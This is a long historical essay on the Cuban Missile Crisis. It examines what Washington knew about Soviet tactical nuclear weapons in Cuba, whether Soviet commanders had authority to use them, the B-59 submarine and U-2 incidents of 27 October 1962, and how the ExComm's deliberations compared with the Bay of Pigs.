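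The Luna rocket is the best test of whether the Americans reasoned well from the evidence they had. A low-level flight on 25 October photographed a launcher at Remedios, in central Cuba, and Kennedy and his advisers heard about it the next day. The Americans called the rocket the Frog and regularly compared it with their own Honest John, which they valued mainly as a nuclear weapon. They also knew it was very inaccurate, estimating that half of the rockets fired would land more than 270 metres from the target, or more than 1,500 metres with some versions. A conventional warhead of that size did serious damage only within tens of metres, so a Luna made little sense without a nuclear one.

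Scholars disagree about what officials concluded from this. The National Security Archive's editors, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, write that American planners discounted the possibility that tactical warheads were in Cuba or that anyone would use them. Coleman argues that officials always presumed that the Lunas were nuclear. He notes that they had many chances to deny it, in public and in private, and almost never did. The one exception he found is a State Department memorandum of 29 October, drafted by Raymond Garthoff, which wrongly stated that the Lunas could not deliver nuclear weapons.

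Both accounts could be true if officials held the presumption without acting on it. The ExComm recordings contain no immediate discussion of the Lunas after the news of 26 October, and in early November McNamara and Bundy agreed to leave them off the list of weapons the Soviets had to remove. The military commanders' planning shows that they took the news more seriously, but even they still described an invasion as workable if nobody used nuclear weapons. This is closer to (b), faulty inference, than to (a), although guessing that the Lunas had no nuclear warheads was not foolish, because the Soviets were then supplying launchers to their East European allies while keeping the warheads themselves.

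Nobody in Washington knew that there were FKR cruise missiles in Cuba, although 80 of the 98 tactical nuclear warheads there were for them. American analysts counted about 150 cruise missiles, which was fairly accurate, but took them all for Sopkas, which carried conventional warheads and defended the coast against ships. The Sopkas stood at four working sites, while the FKRs seem to have been the missiles that the analysts first saw in crates. The mistake was mostly due to missing information, because the analysts could not have inferred much from a photograph of a crate even with better reasoning.

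That helps explain the shock Gribkov's disclosure caused in Havana in January 1992. According to the Council on Foreign Relations series *TWE Remembers*, McNamara had to hold on to a table to steady himself. He later insisted that the administration had never believed such weapons were in Cuba.

McNamara's surprise was probably sincere, but it was partly the result of forgetting. In a televised briefing in February 1963, he had told reporters that the Frogs could almost certainly fire nuclear warheads, and that he believed nuclear warheads had been moved into Cuba and out again. He may have meant warheads for the long-range missiles. On 20 November 1962, the journalist Marguerite Higgins had reported on the front page of the New York Herald Tribune that the Lunas were in Cuba and that their warheads probably were too. Few people noticed her report, which appeared the day Kennedy announced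 the end of the quarantine.

### Did Soviet commanders have permission to use them?

As far as historians can tell, Soviet officers in Cuba could not fire the R-12s without codes from Moscow. The tactical weapons had no such safeguard, so a crew with a warhead and a launcher could have used them. Historians dispute whether Moscow had given local commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without a further order, which is known as pre-delegation.

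At the 1992 conference, Gribkov said that Moscow had authorised its commanders in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans landed. He presented a draft order of 8 September 1962 that would have let the commanders make that decision themselves if the Americans attacked and they could not reach Moscow. American forces operated under a very similar policy at the time. Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, had never signed the draft, but Gribkov and other Soviet veterans maintained that he had given the commanders the same instruction orally before they left for Cuba.

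The historian Mark Kramer rejected this account. Coleman quotes him as writing that Soviet commanders were "categorically forbidden" to use the weapons without explicit orders from Moscow. Later work by Kramer and the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali established that the unsigned order stayed in a Moscow vault and never reached General Pliev, the Soviet commander. Kramer also noted that the Soviets apparently kept the Luna warheads more than 450 kilometres from the launchers. At that distance, Pliev's crews could not have fired a nuclear Luna at short notice, whatever his orders were.

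Savranskaya and Blanton defend a weaker version of Gribkov's claim. They accept that Khrushchev probably never approved the draft. But on 27 October Moscow sent Pliev a cable strictly forbidding him to use tactical nuclear weapons without its order, and they reason that Soviet leaders would hardly have sent it unless they feared the commanders thought they could use the weapons without one. They add that many of the commanders later said they had received oral permission. They conclude that the Soviets would very probably have used the weapons in their first salvo against a landing.

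This evidence is suggestive but does not establish the conclusion. A government may forbid something because it allowed it earlier, or only because it has become nervous. The veterans were speaking some thirty years later, and an oral instruction leaves no document to check their memories against. On 22 October, Malinovsky had already told Pliev to prepare to repel an attack with all Soviet and Cuban forces except the missile division and the nuclear warheads. In the view of Arms Control Today, this order cancelled whatever authority the commanders believed they had. If so, the permission had lapsed before the most dangerous days.

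Most recent writers lean towards Kramer's view. Radchenko and Zubok, in a passage reprinted by Current (2023), doubt that the Soviets in Cuba had authority to use the short-range weapons against an invasion. *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, in Engelsberg Ideas, also concludes that Pliev probably had no such authority, but warns that a lot depends on the word "probably". CFR writes that the commanders did not need permission from Moscow to fire. Their equipment did allow them to fire without it, but it is doubtful that their orders did.

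An invasion could have turned nuclear even without pre-delegation. Savranskaya and Blanton note that at their 22 October meeting the Soviet leaders had envisaged using tactical weapons against a landing, so Moscow might have given the order itself. Or Pliev's officers, under heavy bombing and perhaps cut off from Moscow, might have disobeyed and used the weapons before they lost them. Only the officers' disobedience would count as (d), loss of control.

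### When a fact is worth knowing

Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much a fact matters to a decision. A fact matters only if learning it could change the decision. Someone who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast gains nothing by reading it.

A simple model shows how this applies to an invasion. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a president values a negotiated settlement at 0, a successful conventional invasion at 10, and an invasion that meets nuclear weapons at −1,000. If *p* is the probability that the defenders have nuclear weapons and will use them, an invasion is worth:

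10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*

The value of information is how much better the president expects to do if he learns the truth before he decides. It is greater than zero only if *p* is below about 1 percent.

| President's estimate of *p* | Decision without the information | Expected value without it | Expected value with it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | Invade | 4.95 | 9.95 | 5 |
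| 50 percent | Settle | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The information improves both presidents' decisions equally by their own standards, but it makes war less likely under the first and more likely under the second. The first would have invaded without it, and now holds back in the one case out of 200 where his troops would face nuclear weapons. The second would have settled, and now invades in the half of cases where it turns out to be safe.

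What Kennedy would have done with the truth depends on what he already suspected, how he learned it and how much of it he learned. The answer differs across the three cases below.

### If Kennedy had known

On 26 October, the CIA had not given Kennedy proof that about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads were in Cuba. McNamara thought that knowing about them might have changed the ExComm's advice and the president's decisions.

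Kennedy seems to have been much more like the second president than the first. He had argued in 1959 that using small nuclear weapons would lead inevitably to using larger ones. On 29 October 1962 David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the Soviets would use tactical nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that he thought everyone would in an extreme situation. He saw a serious risk that the fighting would then get out of control. In December he told advisers that what the Soviets had in Cuba "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". He was presumably talking about the long-range missiles, but the remark suggests he didn't need to know about another hundred warheads to be cautious.

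Kennedy was also already resisting an attack. On the afternoon of 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, formally recommended air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy showed little interest and kept looking for a diplomatic settlement. Proof of the warheads would have given him another reason to do so.

Coleman finds that the discovery of the Lunas did not fundamentally change the advice Kennedy received. This is the best evidence available, but it is not conclusive. The advisers had learned only that a launcher might have nuclear warheads, and it would have been much harder to ignore a hundred warheads they knew were there. They also had only two days to think about the discovery before Khrushchev backed down.

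Knowing about the warheads would have mattered most if Khrushchev had refused the deal. McNamara recalled that by 27 October most of Kennedy's civilian advisers agreed with the Chiefs, who wanted the air strike on Monday 29 October and the invasion a week later. Some of those advisers probably assumed the troops would face a conventional defence. A refusal would have increased the pressure on Kennedy to attack, but proof of the warheads might have split the group pressing him.

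It is less clear that proof would have made the military more cautious. When the Luna photograph reached Admiral Robert Dennison, who would have commanded the invasion, he asked for tactical nuclear weapons, to be used only if the Soviets used theirs first. McNamara and the Chiefs allowed him launchers and howitzers that could fire nuclear weapons, but no warheads without the Chiefs' explicit approval. General William Smith, then an assistant to the Chiefs' chairman, said in 1992 that they had turned Dennison down because there was no evidence of Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba. If he remembered correctly, evidence might have reversed the decision. In that case, Kennedy would have been less likely to order an invasion, but if he had ordered one, both sides would have had nuclear weapons from the start.

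Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how the modern Soviet equipment in Cuba affected the invasion plans. Taylor replied in a memorandum on 2 November that the plans were still "adequate and feasible" if nobody used nuclear weapons, and that the United States should expect about 18,500 casualties in the first ten days. If Cuban leaders were "foolhardy" enough to use nuclear weapons, he wrote, American forces would respond at once with overwhelming nuclear force against military targets. He admitted that there was no experience on which to base a casualty estimate for such a battle. He expected heavy losses at first but thought that rapid retaliation would soon end them.

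Taylor considered the right possibility, but he was wrong about who controlled the weapons, which were in Soviet hands, and he did not know about the FKRs aimed at Guantánamo. His figure of 18,500 also comes from a period when American intelligence was counting only about half the Soviet troops. But his main assumption was that American firepower would quickly win the battle after the first nuclear explosion, whereas Kennedy expected the fighting to spread. They could not have learned from more photographs which of them was right.

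Full knowledge could also have made the crisis harder to end. Garthoff argued that if the Americans had known about the hundred or so tactical warheads, doubts about whether all of them had been removed would have seriously plagued the settlement, because verifying that none remained would have been nearly impossible. This is persuasive, given that Castro was refusing to admit inspectors and Kennedy's Republican critics were already claiming that the Soviets had hidden long-range missiles in caves. On 7 November Bundy argued against adding the short-range missiles to the American demands because Khrushchev would think that Washington was simply squeezing him. Bundy could hardly have made that argument if Washington had confirmed that there were a hundred nuclear warheads in Cuba.

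### If Moscow had announced them

McNamara asked the Soviets in 2002 how the tactical weapons could have deterred an invasion, if that was their purpose, when the Americans knew nothing about them.

A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Khrushchev wanted to prevent an invasion, yet he hid the weapons that would have done most to discourage one. One possible explanation is that the Soviet army sent the Luna rockets mainly for use in battle. Soviet planners were putting growing emphasis on nuclear weapons, and the army was supplying the same rockets to its forces in East Germany that summer. Secrecy also suited the larger operation, since announcing nuclear warheads would have invited questions about what else was on the ships.

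By 23 October Kennedy had exposed the R-12s, so Khrushchev had much less to protect by keeping the tactical nuclear weapons secret. Announcing them then would have made an invasion look far more dangerous. The Americans might have suspected a bluff, since Soviet officials had been lying to them about Cuba for weeks, but the Luna photographed on 25 October would have made the claim believable.

But Kennedy could not easily have accepted the weapons once he knew about them. His quarantine proclamation of 23 October covered surface-to-surface missiles and their warheads. He was able to leave the Lunas out of the final demands partly because nobody had proved they were nuclear. An announcement would have put them at the centre of the dispute and given his critics in Congress a strong argument for more pressure. It would also have prompted Dennison to ask for nuclear weapons sooner and with a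 better case.

An open deployment earlier in the year might have worked better. In their estimate of 19 September, US intelligence analysts had accepted that more short-range surface-to-surface missiles could still be considered defensive, although Kennedy's senior advisers had agreed on 4 September that surface-to-surface missiles or nuclear warheads would require them to act. If Khrushchev had publicly sent tactical weapons, and no missiles that could reach Washington, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to risk war over arms that mainly threatened an invading army. He might still have objected, but the weapons would at least have served their stated purpose.

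### If the Americans had found the bunkers

The third possibility is that American analysts had found the buildings where the Soviets stored the warheads. Knowing exactly where the warheads were, and not just that they were in Cuba, could have made war more likely.

Before Kennedy chose the quarantine, the general who would have led the air strike told him that he could not guarantee it would destroy every missile. The missiles were mobile, and one survivor with a warhead could have destroyed an American city. The warheads sat in a small number of bunkers, so a planner who knew where they were could have proposed bombing the bunkers first. The Luna warheads would have been a particularly attractive target because they were stored far from their launchers, and one successful raid might have disarmed all the Lunas.

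Knowing that the warheads existed would therefore have counted against an invasion, while knowing where they were could have counted in favour of an air strike. Knowing the locations would have been quite dangerous, because the analysts could not have been sure that they had found every bunker, and Soviet crews were still carrying warheads ashore on the nights of 26 to 28 October. A raid would have killed the Soviet soldiers guarding the warheads and given any surviving FKR crew near Guantánamo a strong reason to fire before the next raid. Kennedy might have seen these risks, but the strike was never proposed because he did not know where the warheads were.

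Only the first of the three cases points fairly clearly towards peace, and even there the benefit is smaller than the shock of 1992 suggests. Better knowledge would have helped most if Khrushchev had held out and Kennedy had begun to give way to his generals, and least with the decision Kennedy actually faced.

### How Mikoyan took the weapons back

The tactical weapons stayed in Cuba after the settlement of 28 October. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had mentioned them in their letters, and Moscow intended to leave them there secretly. Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan, who had opposed the missiles in May, to make peace with Castro. Mikoyan arrived in Havana on 2 November (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*) and stayed for three weeks.

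Castro was furious that Khrushchev had settled without consulting him. Mikoyan assured the Cubans that they would keep everything except the weapons Khrushchev had promised to remove. On 8 November he proposed to Moscow that Soviet specialists train Cuban soldiers and gradually hand over all the remaining weapons, and Gromyko approved the plan the next day. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Book Reveals Untold Story of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), a notice of the Mikoyan papers, Cuba was about to become the first nuclear power in Latin America.

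Then Khrushchev gave in to an American demand to remove the IL-28s as well. The Cubans now expected more concessions and took their anger out on Mikoyan. On 13 November he tried to reassure Castro that powerful weapons would remain and that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. But Castro ordered his anti-aircraft gunners to fire on low-flying American planes. The Cuban foreign minister sent a message to Cuba's representative at the United Nations saying that the country still had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them.

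Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control Castro and that giving him nuclear weapons would be too dangerous. Late on 21 November or just after midnight, he cabled Moscow to suggest telling the Cubans that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. He had almost certainly made the law up. The Presidium agreed to his suggestion in the morning.

That evening Mikoyan spent more than four hours with Castro and the other Cuban leaders. Castro pleaded to keep the weapons. He pointed out that the Americans did not know about them, that the Soviets would not need to maintain a base, and that the Cubans could hide the warheads in caves. Mikoyan refused.

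Historians disagree about who decided to return the warheads. Coleman, following Fursenko and Naftali, writes that Khrushchev decided after learning on 15 November that Castro had ordered his gunners to fire, and sent Pliev the order on 20 November. Savranskaya and Blanton think Mikoyan played the leading part. They suspect that the order was a draft or is misdated, because it names a different ship and Mikoyan was still asking for permission two days later. Their version fits the cables better, but the two accounts are compatible if Khrushchev was already moving towards the same conclusion.

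Moscow had planned to give Castro nuclear weapons without knowing how he would behave with them. It found out over three weeks of conversation and changed the plan. Here better information did reduce the danger, partly because Mikoyan was there to gather it and Khrushchev was by then willing to listen.

The same facts did not change Castro's mind. He knew that the warheads were there, and he was certain that an invasion would bring nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear. When McNamara asked him in 1992 whether he would have recommended using them, he answered, "Yes, I would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons." He and Mikoyan disagreed about whether Cuba's independence was worth that risk, so their dispute falls under (c), conflicting interests.

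On 20 November, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that all the nuclear weapons had left Cuba. Soviet troops did not begin taking the warheads to Mariel until 25 November, and they finished loading them on 30 November. On 29 November, Kennedy told the ExComm that he would rather leave the Soviet troops and their Lunas on the island than give a formal guarantee that the United States would not invade.

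## What nearly went wrong on 27 October without any leader ordering it?

On Saturday 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, another strayed over the Soviet Far East, and a Soviet submarine captain reportedly called for his nuclear torpedo to be readied. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ordered any of this. Kennedy learned about the planes within hours, but the torpedo incident did not become public until 1995.

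### A signal that never arrived

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American navy was hunting the submarines without knowing they had nuclear weapons.

Accounts differ about when a captain could fire a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) writes that the captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, sailed aboard B-59. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he quoted the commanders' battle instructions, which allowed them to use conventional weapons on the orders of the head of the navy or in response to an armed attack. The part he quoted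 did not mention nuclear weapons. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on another boat, B-130, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. The crews had the weapon on board and could seldom reach headquarters.

Washington tried to prevent a misunderstanding. On 23 October McNamara instructed the navy to signal submarines to surface and identify themselves, but not to attack them. Under the procedure the navy circulated the next day, ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine should then surface heading east. The explosives were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received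 it.

Arkhipov recalled that the submarines did receive a different message on 23 October, when naval headquarters radioed them to go on full alert and warned them of possible American provocations. For other news the crews relied on snatches of American public radio, from which they gathered that the situation was tense. A captain who knew only this had little reason to think that an explosion beside his hull was a harmless signal. John Peterson, an American officer whose destroyer had dropped some of the charges on B-59, conceded in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different from below.

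### What happened aboard B-59

By 27 October the aircraft carrier *Randolph* and its escorts had surrounded B-59. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* (2002) gives the fullest description of conditions inside. Orlov, who led the team that intercepted American radio traffic, recalled that the batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, and up to 60°C in the engine compartment. Carbon dioxide had built up so much that men on duty fainted one after another. Depth charges exploded right beside the hull for about four hours, and then the Americans used something that felt much stronger.

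The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had failed to reach the General Staff. Orlov says Savitsky became furious, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started up above.

Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk. So did Ryurik Ketov, captain of another of the submarines, B-4, in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises.

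| | Orlov | Arkhipov | Ketov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where he was | Aboard B-59, but not on the conning tower during the encounter on the surface | On the conning tower with Savitsky | On a different submarine |
| When the danger came | Before surfacing, under the depth charges | After surfacing at night, as planes flew over with searchlights and guns | After surfacing, for the same reasons |
| What Savitsky did | He ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. | The lights blinded him, and he could not give any order. | He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. |
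| What stopped him | He mastered his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. | His sight returned, and he could tell that the plane was firing past the boat. | A signaller and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him down. |

Savitsky had died by 1997, which left Arkhipov as the only eyewitness to events on the tower, and a reluctant one. He gave his talk in response to a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's memories. He considered the article part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He had also probably drafted the submarine commanders' report of December 1962, which left the incident out. In his talk he used the word "nuclear" only when he quoted the article's headline, and he did not mention his own part in the incident.

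Even so, he came close to confirming the story. He said that a commander under fire could have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively, without contemplation", and that once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. He described this as a possibility, but Ketov said that it began to happen.

Ketov was not there, so he must have heard the story from others. Two officers who were aboard B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also said that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, though neither saw the exchange on the tower. But Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so he seems to have changed his mind. Savitsky probably did call for the nuclear torpedo. It is much less clear whether he did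 so before or after surfacing, and he may have lost his temper twice.

In a popular version of the story, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by casting the deciding vote. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed with Savitsky's order, and that the consent of these two men would normally have been enough to launch. In this version, Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. But none of the three accounts above describes a vote. Orlov names the same three men, but he says that Savitsky consulted the other two before deciding to surface, and he does not say that Maslennikov wanted to fire. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov intervened because he had noticed something that Savitsky had missed. The evidence points to an officer who stayed calm, rather than a rule that prevented the launch.

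If the Soviet accounts are right, the Americans at the scene also went further than Washington intended. The University of Chicago sociologist Glaeser writes in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) that McNamara had strictly forbidden the navy to use live ammunition against Soviet vessels. Arkhipov counted 12 low flights over B-59 and more than 300 shells fired. Firing past a submarine may not have technically broken McNamara's order, but it could easily have looked like an attack.

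B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations and stayed on the surface to charge its batteries. By 30 October it had dived and escaped. With the men exhausted and the machines failing, Orlov thought the greatest danger was an accident rather than an unauthorised decision to fire. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's representative on board. He then told his subordinates that he would never use it "because we would go up with it if we did", according to Peter Huchthausen, an American veteran of the hunt. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that bad communications and broken equipment may have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

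### The two U-2s

Washington had sent Major Anderson's U-2 to photograph eastern Cuba, and a Soviet missile hit it shortly after 11 a.m., Washington time. Moscow had not ordered the attack, and General Pliev had told his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation. According to Glaeser, Pliev fell ill and nobody could reach him, so his deputies decided on their own to fire. They had spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion, and they had learned in training that bombers usually follow a reconnaissance plane.

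Castro may also have influenced the deputies. He had ordered his own gunners to fire on American planes, and Dobbs (2008) writes in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Castro persuaded the Soviets to do the same. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents, also puts him at the centre of that day's decisions to fire. This fits Glaeser's account if Castro's pressure made the deputies more willing to act without their commander.

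News that Anderson was missing arrived at 2:03 p.m., according to HistoryNet. Many of Kennedy's advisers thought the attack was a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin that cancelled Khrushchev's earlier offer to negotiate. His military advisers in particular urged him to bomb at least the missile site responsible, but he decided against it. McNamara also wrongly told Kennedy that an anti-aircraft shell had hit a navy reconnaissance plane that afternoon. The Cubans had fired at the navy's planes but missed.

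Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in the other U-2 at 4 a.m., Washington time, to sample the air near the North Pole for radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights dazzled him, so he could not take reliable bearings from the stars, and a compass is useless so close to the pole. Around noon, when he should have been landing, he crossed into the Soviet Union more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. Two American fighters armed with nuclear missiles went up to escort him home.

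No one had decided to fly near the Soviet Union that day. Dobbs (2008), in a magazine extract from his book on the crisis, found that nobody at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had considered suspending the sampling missions. SAC was the part of the Air Force that ran America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that the missions were continuing. Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, had been busy with the U-2 flights over Cuba and found out when SAC telephoned to ask what he was doing with a plane over Russia.

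SAC could follow Maultsby's position because it was intercepting Soviet air-defence signals. But it didn't tell him where he was, since that might have revealed the interception to the Soviets. A navigator in Alaska worked out independently that Maultsby was far to the west, because the navigator could see the sun starting to rise and Maultsby couldn't. The navigators told Maultsby to turn until the constellation Orion was off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel on the way and glided to an airstrip on the Alaskan coast.

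At 1:41 p.m., 101 minutes after the plane had entered Soviet airspace, McNamara learned that it was missing. He told Kennedy four minutes later. The news prompted Kennedy's remark about the man who "doesn't get the word", but nobody had ordered the sampling flights to stop. McNamara could have done so five days earlier if anyone had thought to ask him. After Maultsby landed, McNamara recalled a second U-2 already on its way to the pole and cancelled all the sampling flights, according to the National Security Archive (2008).

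Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, has speculated that Air Force officers deliberately let the flight go ahead to provoke a war. The Air Force had not published its investigation by 2008, so his theory is hard to rule out completely, but an oversight explains the known facts.

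### The alert

Khrushchev's fear was easier to understand because American bombers were ready to attack. SAC had been at DEFCON 2 since 24 October, and by the 27th, according to Dobbs, it had nearly 3,000 nuclear warheads aimed at the Soviet Union.

Unlike the two U-2 incidents, the alert was something commanders ordered deliberately, but it made any loss of control more dangerous. A leader may keep the authority to order a nuclear attack, but someone else has to be physically able to carry it out. Glaeser points out that bomber crews had that ability as soon as they left their bases, and submarine crews as soon as they left port. He also doubts that SAC could have fought a limited nuclear war. Kennedy and McNamara had asked for a more flexible war plan, but the new one still used about 3,500 nuclear weapons, and the crews had spent years practising for an all-out attack.

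According to an unproven account, a missile crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa received an order to launch that night. The local commander reportedly questioned the order because it did not match the alert level and asked his superiors to confirm it, and they withdrew it. The account rests on what people have said since, and Glaeser notes that nobody has found a document to support it.

### Why armies slip out of control

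Glaeser thinks that calling all this a run of accidents hides how predictable such events are. In his view, an army on the edge of war works differently from the same army in barracks. In peacetime a soldier gets ahead by following regulations, and his orders come through reliable channels. In the field he is tired and frightened and wants to survive, and the officer beside him matters more than a general thousands of miles away.

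This describes Pliev's deputies and B-59 quite well. It fits Maultsby's flight less well, because the trouble there was a peacetime routine that continued during the crisis. Communications were also poor on the American side, where Dobbs found that overloaded circuits delayed messages marked "emergency" by four hours.

Glaeser adds that each leader believed the other had full control of his forces, so each was likely to mistake a local decision for a deliberate move by his opponent, as Kennedy's advisers did when they heard about Anderson. The shooting falls under (d), loss of control, but the advisers' reading of it falls under (b), faulty inference. Even after the missile had hit the plane, an adviser could have helped with the second problem simply by pointing out that a Soviet officer in Cuba might have acted alone.

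Good advice would have been much less useful on B-59. Savitsky would probably have recognised the depth charges as signals to surface if he had known the surfacing procedure. His government had the procedure but could not reach him, so by the evening of 27 October no adviser in the White House or the Kremlin could have told him anything in time.

To prevent the danger, an adviser would have had to get the deployments or the rules changed days earlier. If McNamara had known about the nuclear torpedoes, he might not have approved dropping explosives on the submarines. In Moscow, an adviser could have suggested leaving the nuclear torpedoes at home, or recalling the boats when Kennedy announced the quarantine. The Soviet navy did recall another submarine, B-75, at that point. It carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked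 them. But headquarters left B-59 and the other three where they were.

### Did the leaders choose these risks?

President Kennedy knew that the submarines were dangerous. On 24 October McNamara explained to the ExComm how the navy would signal to them with practice depth charges, and Robert Kennedy wrote in his notes that those minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President". The President put his hand to his face and closed his fist. He asked whether there was some way to avoid having the first exchange with a Russian submarine, but the navy went ahead with the signalling.

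The Soviet leaders also knew of the plan to put a nuclear torpedo on each submarine, which a report to the Presidium had described on 25 September. Arkhipov, citing the American naval writer Norman Polmar, said that on 24 October Khrushchev threatened to have his submarines destroy American ships if they searched Soviet merchant vessels. This threat depended on having submarines in the area, even if he could barely communicate with them.

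One could therefore argue that these dangers resulted from the leaders' choices and were part of a confrontation both men had knowingly entered. Dobbs thinks the real danger of war came from events that neither leader fully controlled, but he still holds both partly responsible for the crisis. Any of these risks that a leader took as brinkmanship would fall under (c), conflicting interests.

This is partly right about the submarines. Kennedy accepted some risk of a clash at sea, although he did not know it could be nuclear. He had distrusted military assurances since serving in the Second World War, when he concluded that "the military always screws up everything". He must have expected something to go wrong, even if he could not say what.

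The argument applies less well to the planes. Nobody weighed the risk of Maultsby's flight, because the people who could have done so did not know it was happening. Khrushchev was offering a trade on the day his officers killed Anderson, and the shooting made a deal harder to reach. Although the leaders chose the confrontation, neither chose these incidents, and firmer control of their forces would have prevented them.

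But firmer control has its own dangers. Glaeser observes that a force that cannot act without orders is easy to destroy, because the enemy only has to cut its communications. Governments therefore give field commanders some freedom, and a commander on the spot sometimes judges better than his superiors could, as Arkhipov apparently did. No one can know beforehand whether the commander or his superiors will judge better. Glaeser concludes that no system of control can make nuclear weapons safe, and that governments should abolish them, probably starting with the tactical ones.

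## Did the ExComm's way of deliberating lead Kennedy to a better decision?

Kennedy's advisers had no control over what happened aboard B-59, but they could influence whether the United States bombed Cuba. On 16 October, the day Kennedy learned of the missiles, he expected to destroy them from the air. On 22 October he announced a quarantine instead. Psychologists and political scientists have long credited the change to the way the ExComm deliberated. If they are right, good deliberation removed much of the danger on the American side, and other governments could copy the method.

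### The lesson of the Bay of Pigs

Many of the ExComm's members had approved the Bay of Pigs landing eighteen months earlier. The CIA had drawn up the plan under President Eisenhower, and its officials presented and defended it to Kennedy. About 1,400 exiles went ashore in April 1961, and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200 of them within days. Arthur Schlesinger had warned Kennedy against the landing in private memoranda, but he said little in the meetings.

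The psychologist Irving Janis read an account of those meetings and recognised behaviour he had seen in his research on close-knit groups such as air crews and infantry platoons. *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies* describes one of his examples, a support group for smokers whose members began pressing one another to accept that hardly anyone could quit. Janis concluded that they cared more about keeping the group going than about quitting, since members who quit would have had no reason to meet. He used the word groupthink for this behaviour, in which members of a group seek agreement so eagerly that they stop testing what they agree on.

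Janis also blamed groupthink for the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, American mistakes over Korea in 1950 and the escalation in Vietnam. These groups considered only one or two options, failed to consult experts they could easily have reached, shielded their leader from doubts and made no plans for setbacks. He contrasted them with two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War.

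In October 1962 Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days so that the ExComm could debate before Moscow, Congress or the press forced him to act. He missed several meetings, partly because he had to keep up his public schedule, and his advisers talked more freely without him. On 19 October they split into two teams, one for an air strike and one for a blockade. Each team wrote out its plan, criticized the other's and revised its own in response. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen had the job of challenging every proposal.

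| | Bay of Pigs, April 1961 | ExComm, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the plans | Mainly the CIA officials who had written them | Two rival teams, and two appointed critics |
| Outside knowledge | The planners did not consult the CIA's own analysts or the State Department's intelligence staff. | Llewellyn Thompson, until recently ambassador in Moscow, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, took part. |
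| The president | He sat in on the main discussions. | He stayed away from several. |
| If the plan failed | The exiles were to escape to mountains about 80 miles away, across swamps. | The armed forces had air strikes and an invasion ready. |

The political scientist Alexander George formalized the idea in 1972. Under what he called multiple advocacy, advisers with different views compete in front of the president, and a neutral official keeps the contest fair. George thought this could work only if the rivals had roughly equal information, influence and skill in argument, if the president took part, and if there was enough time. He also listed ways it could fail, including that an unpopular option might have no advocate.

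Janis also proposed remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate and holding a "second chance" meeting after the group has agreed. He called them hypotheses because he had no research to prove that they worked. He based them partly on the missile crisis, so the crisis is not an independent test of them.

### From air strike to quarantine

At the end of the first meeting on 16 October, Kennedy told his advisers that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. He left open only whether to bomb other military targets and whether to invade. The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of Presidential Decision Making* attributes this early leaning to the military chiefs, who seemed bent on making up for the Bay of Pigs. But Taylor was the only chief in the ExComm, and the president and his civilian advisers needed little persuading that day.

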